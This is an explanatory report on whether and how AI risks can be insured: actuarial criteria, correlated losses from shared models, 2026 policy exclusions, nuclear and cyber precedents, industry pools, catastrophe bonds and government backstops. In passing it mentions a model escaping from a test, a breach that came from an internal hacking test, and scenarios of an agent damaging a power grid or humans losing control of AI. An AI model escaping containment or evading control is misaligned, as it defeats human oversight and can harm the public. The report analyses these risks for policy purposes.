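Insurers have a standard checklist, published by Baruch Berliner in 1982, for deciding whether they can cover a new risk. The Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry, applied the checklist to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers look for | The association's view of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern | Hard to judge, because few people have the skills or tools to validate AI systems |
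| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can pay for | Failures in healthcare, finance or widely used code could be catastrophic |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per accident | Potentially high, because of fines and damaged reputations |
| Loss frequency | Enough accidents to learn from | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | A small gap between what customer and insurer know | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and how customers manage them |
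| Premiums | A price that covers losses but that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small businesses |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Policymakers may object to cover for harmful or biased content |
| Law | Rules clear enough to define the risk | Copyright, liability and AI law keep changing |

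The first five criteria are actuarial, meaning they concern the statistics of losses and what the insurer knows about them. The association found all the most serious problems among these five. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a summary of the same research, singles out the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS lists loss frequency instead of average loss, which seems inconsistent with the association's view that there will soon be enough accidents to study.

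The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and it was mainly considering ordinary businesses that use AI. Frontier developers look worse on some of the criteria, because their worst accidents could be much larger and the 160-year calculation in the last section suggests that catastrophes will stay too rare to learn from. But they may look better on information asymmetry. There are so few frontier developers that an insurer could afford to send engineers to each of them, which it couldn't do for 10,000 small businesses with chatbots.

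Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the association's report, describes two further difficulties. Models keep changing, so it is hard to choose when to assess one. Most information about a company's AI also stays inside the company, whereas outsiders can often judge its defences against hackers from public data.

The association also surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for businesses in six countries. Over 90% wanted cover for generative AI. Demand was strongest among firms that used AI most or had already had a severe failure, which hints at adverse selection. Compulsory insurance would reduce that problem, but it wouldn't help insurers identify which firms were safer.

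### Ten thousand policies and one model

An insurer doesn't need to know which customer will have an accident if it has many customers and their accidents are unrelated. With AI, the accidents may be closely related, because thousands of businesses can depend on the same model.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay out $1 million, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a claim. In one case, the customers use unrelated systems. In the other, they all use the same model, which has a 1% yearly chance of developing a fault that harms them all.

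| | Unrelated systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in most years | $80–120 million | Nothing |
| Claims in the worst year of a typical century | About $124 million | $10 billion |

With unrelated systems, an insurer that had $130 million available could pay every claim in about 998 years out of 1,000. With the shared model, it would need $10 billion to do the same. Investors expect a return on the money they put at risk. If they want 8% a year on whatever the insurer holds beyond its average claims, each policy would have to cost about $10,200 in the unrelated case and $89,200 in the shared one, before running costs, even though each customer is equally likely to have an accident in both.

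Most real insurers would be somewhere in between. If the correlation between any two policies is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of claims, which measures how far it usually strays from the average, is

√[n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

where n is the number of policies. When ρ is zero, the standard deviation is about 10 claims. When ρ is 0.01, which would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two customers, it is about 100. Selling more policies evens out the unrelated accidents but does nothing about the shared ones.

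*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an inspection camera on a production line whose AI passes an entire defective run, so that one fault leads to thousands of identical claims. Schwarcz and Wolff point to a similar danger in cyber insurance, where an attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit customers in every industry at once. Cyber insurers have limited how much risk they take on and kept deductibles high.

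The variety of AI's uses should help insurers a little, because customers who use a model for different things are less likely to have accidents at the same time. A fault that makes a model misread scans, for example, may not affect a bank that uses it to write letters. The Geneva Association treats the variety as a drawback, because an insurer can't learn much about a hospital's AI from a bank's.

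Property insurers manage flood risk partly by limiting how many houses they cover on one flood plain. An insurer covering AI risk could limit its total cover for businesses that depend on any one model. But according to CSIS, insurers can't see which models their customers use. They could ask, though a business that buys ordinary office software may not know which model the software uses.

### The exclusions of 2026

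Many insurers have responded by securing the right to exclude AI entirely. Most existing business policies don't mention AI, so insurers pay for an accident involving it as they would for any other. The industry calls this "silent" cover. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage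 from a company's products and finished work. The broadest exclusion defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, so it would probably cover an agent that works by writing and running code.

State regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI by April 2026, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, so these figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. If each record is one policy, that is a tiny share of American business insurance, but the standard clauses were only eight months old then.

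The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons expects many arguments over what that means. If a builder asks a chatbot how much weight a scaffold can bear, gets the wrong answer and the scaffold collapses, the exclusion clearly applies. If the chatbot only drafted the email telling workers when to arrive, it probably doesn't. The answer is much less clear if an engineer designed the scaffold with software that had some AI features switched on. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warning that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed they already had cover for generative AI, but some of them may discover after an accident that they don't.

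Still, businesses could insure against many AI losses in late 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers expressly covered some losses, covered others without naming them, and excluded the rest. The insurer AXA XL offers an extension to its cyber policies for companies that build their own generative AI. It covers poisoned training data, careless use of other people's data and some liability under the EU's AI Act. Another insurer, CFC, added AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. Underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern AI before covering them. The specialist policies described earlier are still small, and CSIS reports that OpenAI could get only about $300 million of cover.

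CSIS describes the insurance industry as regulating AI by withdrawing from it. An exclusion can make a company more careful, because the company then bears its own losses. But this works only if the company can pay for them, and an insurer that has excluded the risk has no reason to study it or suggest precautions. People hurt by a small uninsured business may get nothing. The broadest ISO exclusion would make a general liability policy nearly worthless to a frontier developer, since most of what the developer sells is generative AI.

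### The cyber insurance record

About twenty years ago, insurers found that their ordinary policies covered hacking without mentioning it. They excluded it and began to sell separate cyber policies. Schwarcz and Wolff use the history of those policies to argue that insurers will do little to make AI safer. They would start with incident reporting.

Early cyber insurance policies mostly covered breaches of personal data. State laws made companies report those breaches, so insurers had some data on them. Companies didn't have to report ransomware, espionage and most other attacks, and usually didn't, for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. As insurers widened their cover, they collected records of their own claims, but hackers kept changing their methods. Insurers failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and had to double or triple many customers' premiums.

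Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed important technical details. Suppose two companies both say they require a second proof of identity at login, but one requires it for every account and the other only for email. Cyber insurers set premiums mainly by revenue and industry, which are the same for both companies, so each pays $200,000 a year. The second company could protect its other accounts for $50,000 a year, which would cut its expected claims from $100,000 to $40,000. The insurer would save $60,000, but the premium would stay the same, so the company has little reason to spend the money.

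More thorough inspections might have caught the difference. But customers and their brokers wanted a quick, simple process, and an insurer that asked for more risked losing business to a less demanding competitor.

Insurers learned less than one would expect even from paying claims. The lawyers they supplied sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because they worried about later lawsuits, so the insurer's files might not show whether better login security would have stopped an attack. Insurers kept requiring common safeguards, such as firewalls and encryption, without good evidence of which ones worked best.

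Schwarcz and Wolff accept that AI accidents may be easier to predict in one respect, because many of them involve no attacker who adapts to each new defence. That advantage may be small for frontier models, which change so quickly that last year's accidents could be a poor guide to next year's. The small number of frontier developers is a better reason for optimism, because an insurer selling one of them a very large policy could reasonably insist on seeing its logs, whereas a questionnaire may be the only affordable way to assess thousands of small businesses.

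### Recognised and unrecognised risks

Trout takes a more favourable view of cyber insurance, because he asks whether insurers charged enough in total, not whether they charged each customer the right amount. In 2017 the WannaCry attack caused insured losses of about $60 million and the NotPetya attack about $3 billion, but American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of their premiums. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports suggested that premiums had not risen much in response.

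The low 2017 figure for cyber policies makes insurers look better than they were, because much of the NotPetya loss, including a $1.4 billion claim by the drug company Merck, fell on property policies that didn't mention hacking. The figure is therefore little evidence of whether anyone had priced that attack. Policies that don't mention AI could surprise insurers in the same way.

Trout attributes cyber insurers' heavy losses in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when companies suddenly moved to remote work and hackers took advantage. But Schwarcz and Wolff say the ransomware surge began in 2019, before the first lockdowns, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

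Trout looks at several kinds of catastrophe and concludes that insurers price the risks they recognise fairly well, even with little data, but price unrecognised risks badly.

| Risk | Did insurers recognise it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a pandemic | Yes, life insurers had models of epidemics | Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 |
| Long lockdowns | No | Heavy losses on policies covering interrupted business, partly because courts rejected exclusions that insurers had relied on |
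| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Insurers have made a profit, with a limit on what each policy pays |
| Terrorism on the scale of 9/11 | No, most business policies included terrorism at no extra charge | Ruinous losses, after which affordable cover disappeared |

Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. Trout cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers seemed to expect a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. They may have been partly lucky, because insurers charge extra when they are uncertain, which makes an accident look more likely than they believe it is.

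Nuclear insurers also learned to compare the risk at different plants. Inspectors from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that insures the country's reactors, give each site a rating that can raise its premium. Those ratings broadly agree with the federal regulator's reports. Cyber insurers never managed anything similar. Nuclear operators, however, can't switch to a less demanding insurer, because the pool has a monopoly on some of the cover that the law requires. This supports Trout's case for having a single insurer cover frontier developers.

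Whether AI counts as a recognised risk depends on who has to recognise it. In 2020 some insurance groups had staff who modelled epidemics for life insurance, while their colleagues sold business interruption cover without considering epidemics. Similarly, months before the Hugging Face breach, Trout described a model escaping from a test, but that wouldn't have helped an underwriter who renewed an ordinary policy without thinking about AI. Exclusions at least force insurers to notice the risk. Trout points out that governments also failed to foresee 9/11 and the long lockdowns. People writing safety standards would have as much trouble as insurers with a danger that nobody had imagined.

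Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic than Trout. They predict that fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Policies that don't mention AI already cover many AI losses, and Abraham and Sharkey expect explicit AI coverage to grow as cyber insurance did in the United States, where it went from almost nothing to $16.6 billion a year. They would consider each kind of loss separately, so insurers could still cover injuries and property damage despite doubts about insuring another kind of loss.

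They are probably right about everyday accidents. The exclusions weaken their point about silent cover but not their prediction, since cyber insurance also grew after insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies. But a market can grow without making its customers safer, as Abraham's own earlier work with Schwarcz suggests. CSIS says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Most cyber policies also have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, so the market's growth is weak evidence that insurers will cover the most damaging AI accidents.

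### What a crude premium can do

Trout accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's view that AI insurers will have trouble pricing the risk from each company's technology. Insurers can still base premiums on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's industry and the scale of its operations. He thinks even this would help somewhat, because a developer would pay more for doing more of something risky.

Suppose a developer supplies a diagnostic agent to 1,000 hospitals, and the agent causes an average of $100,000 of harm a year at each. The insurer can't judge the software, so it charges the developer $100,000 a year per hospital. The developer earns only $80,000 a year from each of the 300 smallest hospitals, so it stops serving them. If those earnings reflect what the service is worth, the developer should stop, because the agent was doing more harm than good at those hospitals.

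Now suppose a $20 million monitoring system would halve the harm at the other 700 hospitals, from $70 million a year to $35 million. The system is worth buying, but the premium would still be $70 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it. A rival whose agent causes $50,000 of harm per hospital would also pay $100,000 per hospital. The rival would drop its 300 smallest customers too, although serving them would do more good than harm.

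Premiums might not slow frontier developers much. At the prices Trout heard from insurers, $300 million of cover would add less than 1% to the yearly costs of a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years. The $2 billion policy he favours would add roughly 4–6%. Managers would notice that increase, but it seems unlikely to change the outcome of a race for an enormous market.

The insurer also has to base the premium on a measure of scale that rises with the danger. The Hugging Face breach came from an internal test, so if the premium had been based on revenue or number of customers, OpenAI would have paid nothing extra for running it. The computing power a developer uses, or the number of hours its agents spend on hacking tests, would be a better basis.

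An insurer that can't price a precaution can still refuse to cover a developer that doesn't take it. Like binding safety rules, refusing coverage works best for precautions that are easy to check and obviously useful. For other precautions, an insurer may have to wait for evidence from a public incident database.

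## When the damage exceeds what the developer can pay

A court award deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In the running example, an accident would cause $10 billion of damage and has a 2% chance each year. Precaution A costs $50 million a year and halves that chance.

A developer that could pay the full $10 billion saves $100 million a year in expected damages by spending $50 million on A. A developer with only $1 billion can't lose more than that, so A cuts its expected damages by just $10 million, from $20 million to $10 million, and the developer won't buy it.

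Suppose the law requires the smaller developer to buy $6 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The premium is $120 million without A and $60 million with it, so the developer now buys A. If the insurer charges $120 million either way, the developer declines A again, because A then saves it only $10 million, on the $1 billion of its own money still at risk above the policy's limit.

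| Developer | Yearly cost without A | Yearly cost with A | Buys A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 billion, no insurance | $200 million | $150 million | Yes |
| Has $1 billion, no insurance | $20 million | $60 million | No |
| Has $1 billion and $6 billion of cover at a risk-based premium | $140 million | $120 million | Yes |
| Has $1 billion and $6 billion of cover at a flat premium | $140 million | $180 million | No |

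These costs include the precaution, the premium and the damages the developer expects to pay itself. The law has to make the insurance compulsory because the smaller developer expects to lose $20 million a year without it, and so has no reason to pay a $120 million premium. As Trout puts it, such a company is already immune to most of the liability the policy would cover.

Limited assets also encourage companies to engage in too much dangerous activity. If a model is worth $100 million a year to the smaller developer and nothing to anyone else, the developer deploys it without insurance and gains $80 million, even though the expected harm is $200 million. With $6 billion of cover at a risk-based premium, deployment would cost at least $120 million, so the developer would not deploy the model.

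Shavell found that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that buys A owes no damages, so A removes the whole 2% risk of paying and is worth buying for any developer with more than $2.5 billion. Under strict liability, A removes only half of that risk, so it is worth buying only for a developer with more than $5 billion. This counts against Weil's preference for strict liability when a developer has modest assets and no insurance. But negligence has this advantage only if the court knows that A exists.

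Instead of requiring insurance, a government could require developers to own a minimum amount of assets. In the example, $5 billion would be just enough under strict liability. Nobody would have to judge how careful each developer was, which is useful if insurers can't see the risk. But the rule would exclude a small, careful company that an insurer would gladly cover. Trout notes that economic theory supports conflicting conclusions about which requirement works better.

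### What frontier developers could pay

OpenAI's reported insurance cover is a small fraction of what a $10 billion accident would cost. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Another person who knew the policy put the amount much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI already faced.

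Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. EconoFact considers it unclear how much came from Anthropic's own funds. Both companies have reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, but a captive adds no outside money unless it buys cover from another insurer.

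In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The company warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also conceded that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

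Lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an accident is. It is better evidence about the insurance, because Anthropic knows what its own policies cover.

But insurance is only a small part of what these companies could pay with. In November 2026 Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold about $81 billion of shares. The Associated Press reported that the market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading. That is 175 times the $10 billion of damage in the running example. Google, Microsoft and Meta could each pay $10 billion out of a few months' profits.

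### Whether a trillion-dollar company is judgment-proof

A company can't use all of its stock market value to pay victims, because that value is mostly a guess about future profits. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to prospectus figures published by EconoTimes. Much of that loss is probably non-cash accounting charges, but Anthropic clearly doesn't have decades of saved profits. To pay a very large award, it would have to borrow or sell new shares just after a disaster had frightened investors.

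The disaster could also destroy much of the company's value before any court ruled, because customers might leave and the government might suspend its models. Share prices can fall sharply even without a disaster. Within a week of the sale, Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price, and the company was worth over $250 billion less than on its first day, although the shares later recovered.

Even an extremely rich developer can be judgment-proof, in the sense that it can't pay for all the damage it causes. Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion causes an accident that does $500 billion of damage and cuts the company's value by 80%. The company would then be worth $350 billion, so victims would be left at least $150 billion short.

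The developer may still have had enough reason to be careful. Its shareholders have lost the whole $1.75 trillion, more than three times the harm to the victims. A $50 million precaution that cut the yearly chance of this accident from 2% to 1% would be worth $17.5 billion a year to them. If the managers leave it out, they most likely misjudge the risk or feel they must keep up with competitors. This supports Trout's view that having too little money at stake isn't the main problem with the largest developers.

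But two things weaken that incentive. Investors might abandon every AI company after one of them caused a disaster, so a careful developer could lose most of its value because of a rival's mistake. And a company that is already ruined has no financial reason to keep the damage from growing. Suppose an emergency system would reduce the harm from $4 trillion to $2 trillion. It would save other people $2 trillion but save the shareholders nothing, because either amount would bankrupt the company.

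A start-up that adapts a model with published weights may have only a few million dollars with which to pay damages. A rich company could also limit what it has to pay by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, since courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Ringleb and Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Other changes in dangerous industries could explain part of that rise.

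### Texas oil producers and leaking fuel tanks

The best field evidence comes from industries with many small firms. Texas oil producers must plug wells they have finished using, because an unplugged well can pollute groundwater. A producer that went bankrupt could leave the state to pay for the plugging.

From the start of 2002, Texas made producers post a bond, usually from an insurer that promised to pay for the clean-up if the producer didn't. The standard bond ranged from $25,000 for a producer with up to ten wells to $250,000 for one with at least 100. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence. Renewal dates had nothing to do with how careful a company was, so the economist Judson Boomhower could compare producers that had to post a bond early with similar ones that had a few more months.

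In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower reported that about 6% of producers left the market as soon as the rule reached them. These producers were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average. Pollution from wells also fell sharply, though the evidence for that depends more on comparing the years before and after the rule.

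These are the effects to expect if limited assets had been subsidising careless producers. But a bond is stricter than ordinary insurance, because an insurer that pays out on a bond can recover the money from the producer. A producer that stays in business therefore bears its own clean-up costs, so the bond creates little moral hazard.

A study of underground fuel tanks compares risk-based and flat premiums. American law requires most owners of petrol stations to show that they can pay for a leak, typically up to $1 million. Many states set up funds that met this requirement for owners, who paid the same fee or fuel tax whether their tanks were new or rusting. When Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995, owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for tanks that were likely to leak.

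*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of records to compare individual petrol stations in Michigan, which switched to private insurance, with those in nearby states that kept their state funds. The switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, and saved more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm. Owners had responded to the premiums by closing or replacing old tanks before they leaked.

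Both groups of owners had someone else to pay for leaks, so the comparison isolates the effect of the price much better than most studies of drivers do. The comparison matches the last two rows of the table above, where the developer buys A only when A lowers the premium.

The risk of a tank leaking was unusually easy to price, however. Insurers can ask how old a tank is and whether it has a double wall, and they can learn from thousands of past leaks which tanks fail. The average leak in the study cost roughly $130,000. The risks from frontier AI are hard to price because there are only a handful of developers, there have been hardly any large losses, and the damage could exceed an insurer's capital. The two studies make a good case for compulsory insurance for small companies that adapt AI models, at least for accidents that insurers understand. They provide much weaker support for relying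 on insurance to prevent a catastrophe at a leading laboratory.

### How nuclear operators share the cost

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Insurers would not offer enough cover for a major accident, and companies would not build reactors without it. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited operators' liability and provided government money on top of private insurance. Congress later replaced most of that government money with payments from the industry, and has extended the act to 2065.

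| Layer | Who pays | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's private insurer | $500 million per site |
| Second | All the operators in the scheme, after the accident | About $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| Above that | Nobody automatically, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation | No fixed amount |

The two layers together provide a little over $16 billion. The law caps what operators pay into the second layer at about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. No American accident has drawn on the second layer. Compensation after Fukushima in Japan has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times what the American scheme could raise.

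The second layer gives an individual operator little incentive to take care. The scheme covers about 95 reactors, so the owner of the one that failed would pay roughly 1% of the layer, the same share as for any other reactor. Owners still have a strong reason to prevent accidents, because they would lose a very expensive reactor, and a federal regulator inspects every plant. The safety record of American reactors is therefore not evidence that sharing the bill would work without a regulator.

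CSIS also points out that reactors are in known locations and that a nuclear accident happens in one place. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses around the world, and people might argue for years over whether those losses all belonged to one accident. This objection is strongest for faults in widely used products. If an agent escaped from a developer's test and damaged a power grid, the event would look more like a nuclear accident, with one site and one responsible company.

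### An industry pool for AI

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on nuclear insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, GovAI's July 2026 industry report led by AIUC, sets out the most developed plan for layered cover. It argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinated its work on data, standards and pricing. It treats a few extreme risks separately, including biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system.

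CSIS reports that the authors sketch two layers of cover for those risks. The first would be about $500 million of private insurance, and the second would be in the low tens of billions of dollars, funded by the industry. CSIS would have the federal government add money above both layers, but only after Congress has better data on losses.

The industry pool would compensate victims much better than OpenAI's reported $300 million policy, but a crude version would create a lot of moral hazard. Suppose five rich developers share the second layer equally and one of them causes the $10 billion accident. The responsible developer's insurer pays $500 million, and each developer pays $1.9 billion. Precaution A would save the responsible developer $5 million in premiums and $19 million in expected payments to the pool. The total saving of $24 million is less than half of what A costs, so the developer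 would have no financial reason to buy A, though it would have bought A if it had to pay for the whole accident itself.

The five developers together would save $100 million, so the pool has good reason to insist on A. To enforce this, the pool would need the power to inspect its members and expel or fine the careless ones. Alternatively, it could charge the developer responsible for the damage half of the second layer's costs. A would then save that developer $52.5 million, just enough to make it worth buying.

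AI developers are also too few to spread the cost as thinly as nuclear operators do. Five developers would each have to contribute $4 billion to fill a $20 billion layer, compared with $166 million per reactor for nuclear operators.

### Shared residual liability

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed a different arrangement in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), and Weil also suggests it for harms too large to insure. The responsible developer would first pay with everything it has, and the other frontier developers would then share the rest.

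This preserves the incentives of a rich developer, which would still owe the full $10 billion if its own model caused the accident. It doesn't directly change the incentives of the developer with $1 billion, which would still save only $10 million by buying A. But its four rivals would have to pay the other $9 billion, or $2.25 billion each. If the smaller developer had A, each rival would save $22.5 million a year in expected payments. Three of them could together buy A for the smaller developer and still save more than they spent.

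Weil sees this as an advantage, because every company would have a stake in how carefully its rivals behave. But companies might not be able to act on that stake. The smaller developer would have to show its rivals how it tests its models, and it might regard those methods as a trade secret. Competition law may also limit how far leading companies can cooperate to restrain another one.

The plan could also encourage reckless newcomers. Several trillion-dollar companies would back the promises of a start-up with almost no money, and the start-up would pay them nothing. Requiring each developer to hold a minimum level of assets or insurance would limit the problem. Established companies would probably lobby for a high minimum because it would also keep out competitors.

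### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already sell some of their risk from hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Its estimate of the price starts with an average loss of 2% of the fund each year. Investors would demand this amount plus another four to six times as much for taking on a risk they don't understand well:

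2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide about $350–500 million. The market might reach $3–5 billion within years, according to the article, particularly if governments made the bonds compulsory. Even a market of that size would cover at most half of a $10 billion accident.

The main advantage for victims is that the money is already in the fund, so they could collect it even if the accident had bankrupted the developer and emptied the industry pool. An AI disaster would probably drive down AI companies' shares, which makes the bonds less attractive to investors who own those shares. Some investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

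The high price could also create a strong incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer had to provide a $1 billion bond, and investors believed that precaution A would halve the risk. If they kept the same mark-up, the yearly cost would fall from $100–140 million to $50–70 million, saving at least $50 million, which is enough to pay for A. An insurance policy priced at its expected claims would need a limit several times larger to create the same incentive.

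This works only if the price depends on whether the developer takes precaution A. The proposal relies on an independent index of each developer's safety, which doesn't exist yet and would have the same difficulties as an insurer's assessment. If the index didn't reflect A, the developer would pay the high price whether or not it took the precaution.

The bond also needs a clear rule for when it pays. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power, would be quicker, but the payment might not match the harm. It could also tempt the developer to hide the event if the pay-out would damage its reputation more than it helped. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total. That avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but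 AI Frontiers acknowledges that it weakens each developer's incentive to prevent its own accidents.

### A backstop like the one for terrorism

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to bring back the affordable terrorism cover that had disappeared after the 11 September attacks. Once the Treasury has certified an attack and total losses are large enough, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums, and the federal government pays 80% of the insured losses above that. The programme is capped at $100 billion a year, but Weil says Congress could set a different limit for AI.

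Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, though the government can recover some of its costs through later charges on policyholders. According to CSIS, the AIUC-led report treats the programme as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard.

Subsidising insurance against AI accidents would probably create more moral hazard than subsidising terrorism insurance does. The owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack it, so subsidising the owner's insurance doesn't cause many attacks. An AI developer has more influence over whether its model causes an accident, because it chooses how to build and test the model.

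Suppose that, for the developer with $1 billion of assets and $6 billion of cover, the insurer pays the first $500 million of a loss and the government pays 80% of the remaining $5.5 billion. The insurer now expects to pay $1.6 billion after an accident instead of $6 billion. Precaution A lowers a risk-based premium by only $16 million and saves the developer $10 million of its own money, so the developer doesn't buy it, although it would have without the government's help.

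A government guarantee to cover AI developers' largest losses weakens their incentive to take precautions, but the government can reduce this problem by charging for the guarantee. Britain's terrorism insurance pool, Pool Re, pays the Treasury for one. Charging less to developers that take more precautions would restore the incentive, but officials would then have to assess the developers' safety themselves. CSIS recommends that federal money cover only losses above a large amount paid by the industry, which also leaves developers with more to lose.

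Moral hazard also exists without an official backstop. Governments often rescue victims and important companies after a disaster, and a developer that expects this may take more risk. Trout lists this expectation among the reasons companies take too little care. An official backstop with a price and a fixed limit could be better than an unofficial one with neither, provided the government sticks to the limit after a disaster.

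The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. CSIS points to Merck's insurance claim after the NotPetya cyberattack, which led to years of argument over whether a war exclusion applied. CSIS recommends that Congress specify the type of failure, the minimum loss and the official who decides whether an event qualifies.

### Harms that no payment can deter

All these arrangements raise the amount victims could collect, but none could cover the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about nine times Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. A pandemic created with an AI model's help could cost as much or more. If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to bring a claim. If a group used AI to seize power, or people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no court able to enforce a judgment.

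No rule about who pays can give developers a proportionate reason to prevent harms that exceed what they can pay. The people who run AI companies have personal reasons to avoid a disaster that could kill them and their families, but they may accept that risk for a chance at great wealth, and they would be imposing it on billions of others who would get none of the money.

Insurance doesn't solve the problem, because insurers can go bankrupt too. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its insurer has $20 billion. A precaution that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. The insurer would expect to save only $10 million a year, since it can't lose more than $20 billion, so it would cut the premium by at most that much. Adding government money would help survivors, but it wouldn't make the developer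 or the insurer more careful.

This is why even Weil wants public oversight of the most extreme risks. Punitive damages for near misses could make a developer pay some of the cost while it still can, but only if the danger causes smaller accidents first. Under a safety standard, an official who finds that a developer has left out a required precaution can fine it or suspend its model without waiting for an accident, while the developer still has money and customers to lose.

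## Whether early liability speeds, slows or distorts development

A developer that expects to pay for accidents may build less, spend more on safety, or spend its safety budget on different things. One company could do all three by cancelling a risky product, hiring more safety researchers for the others, and having a lawyer check what the researchers write. Building less is sometimes better, since some models would do more harm than good. Critics of early liability worry that companies won't build some useful products, and that some safety work will help companies in court without making their products safer.

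### Research under ordinary liability

Moderate liability seems to increase research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At the average level in the data, liability costs raised research and development, relative to the size of the business, by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense because courts were increasingly holding companies liable for unsafe designs. Very high liability costs reduced research and development. The study compares different companies, so part of the link may exist because inventive companies sell newer, riskier products and pay more for insurance.

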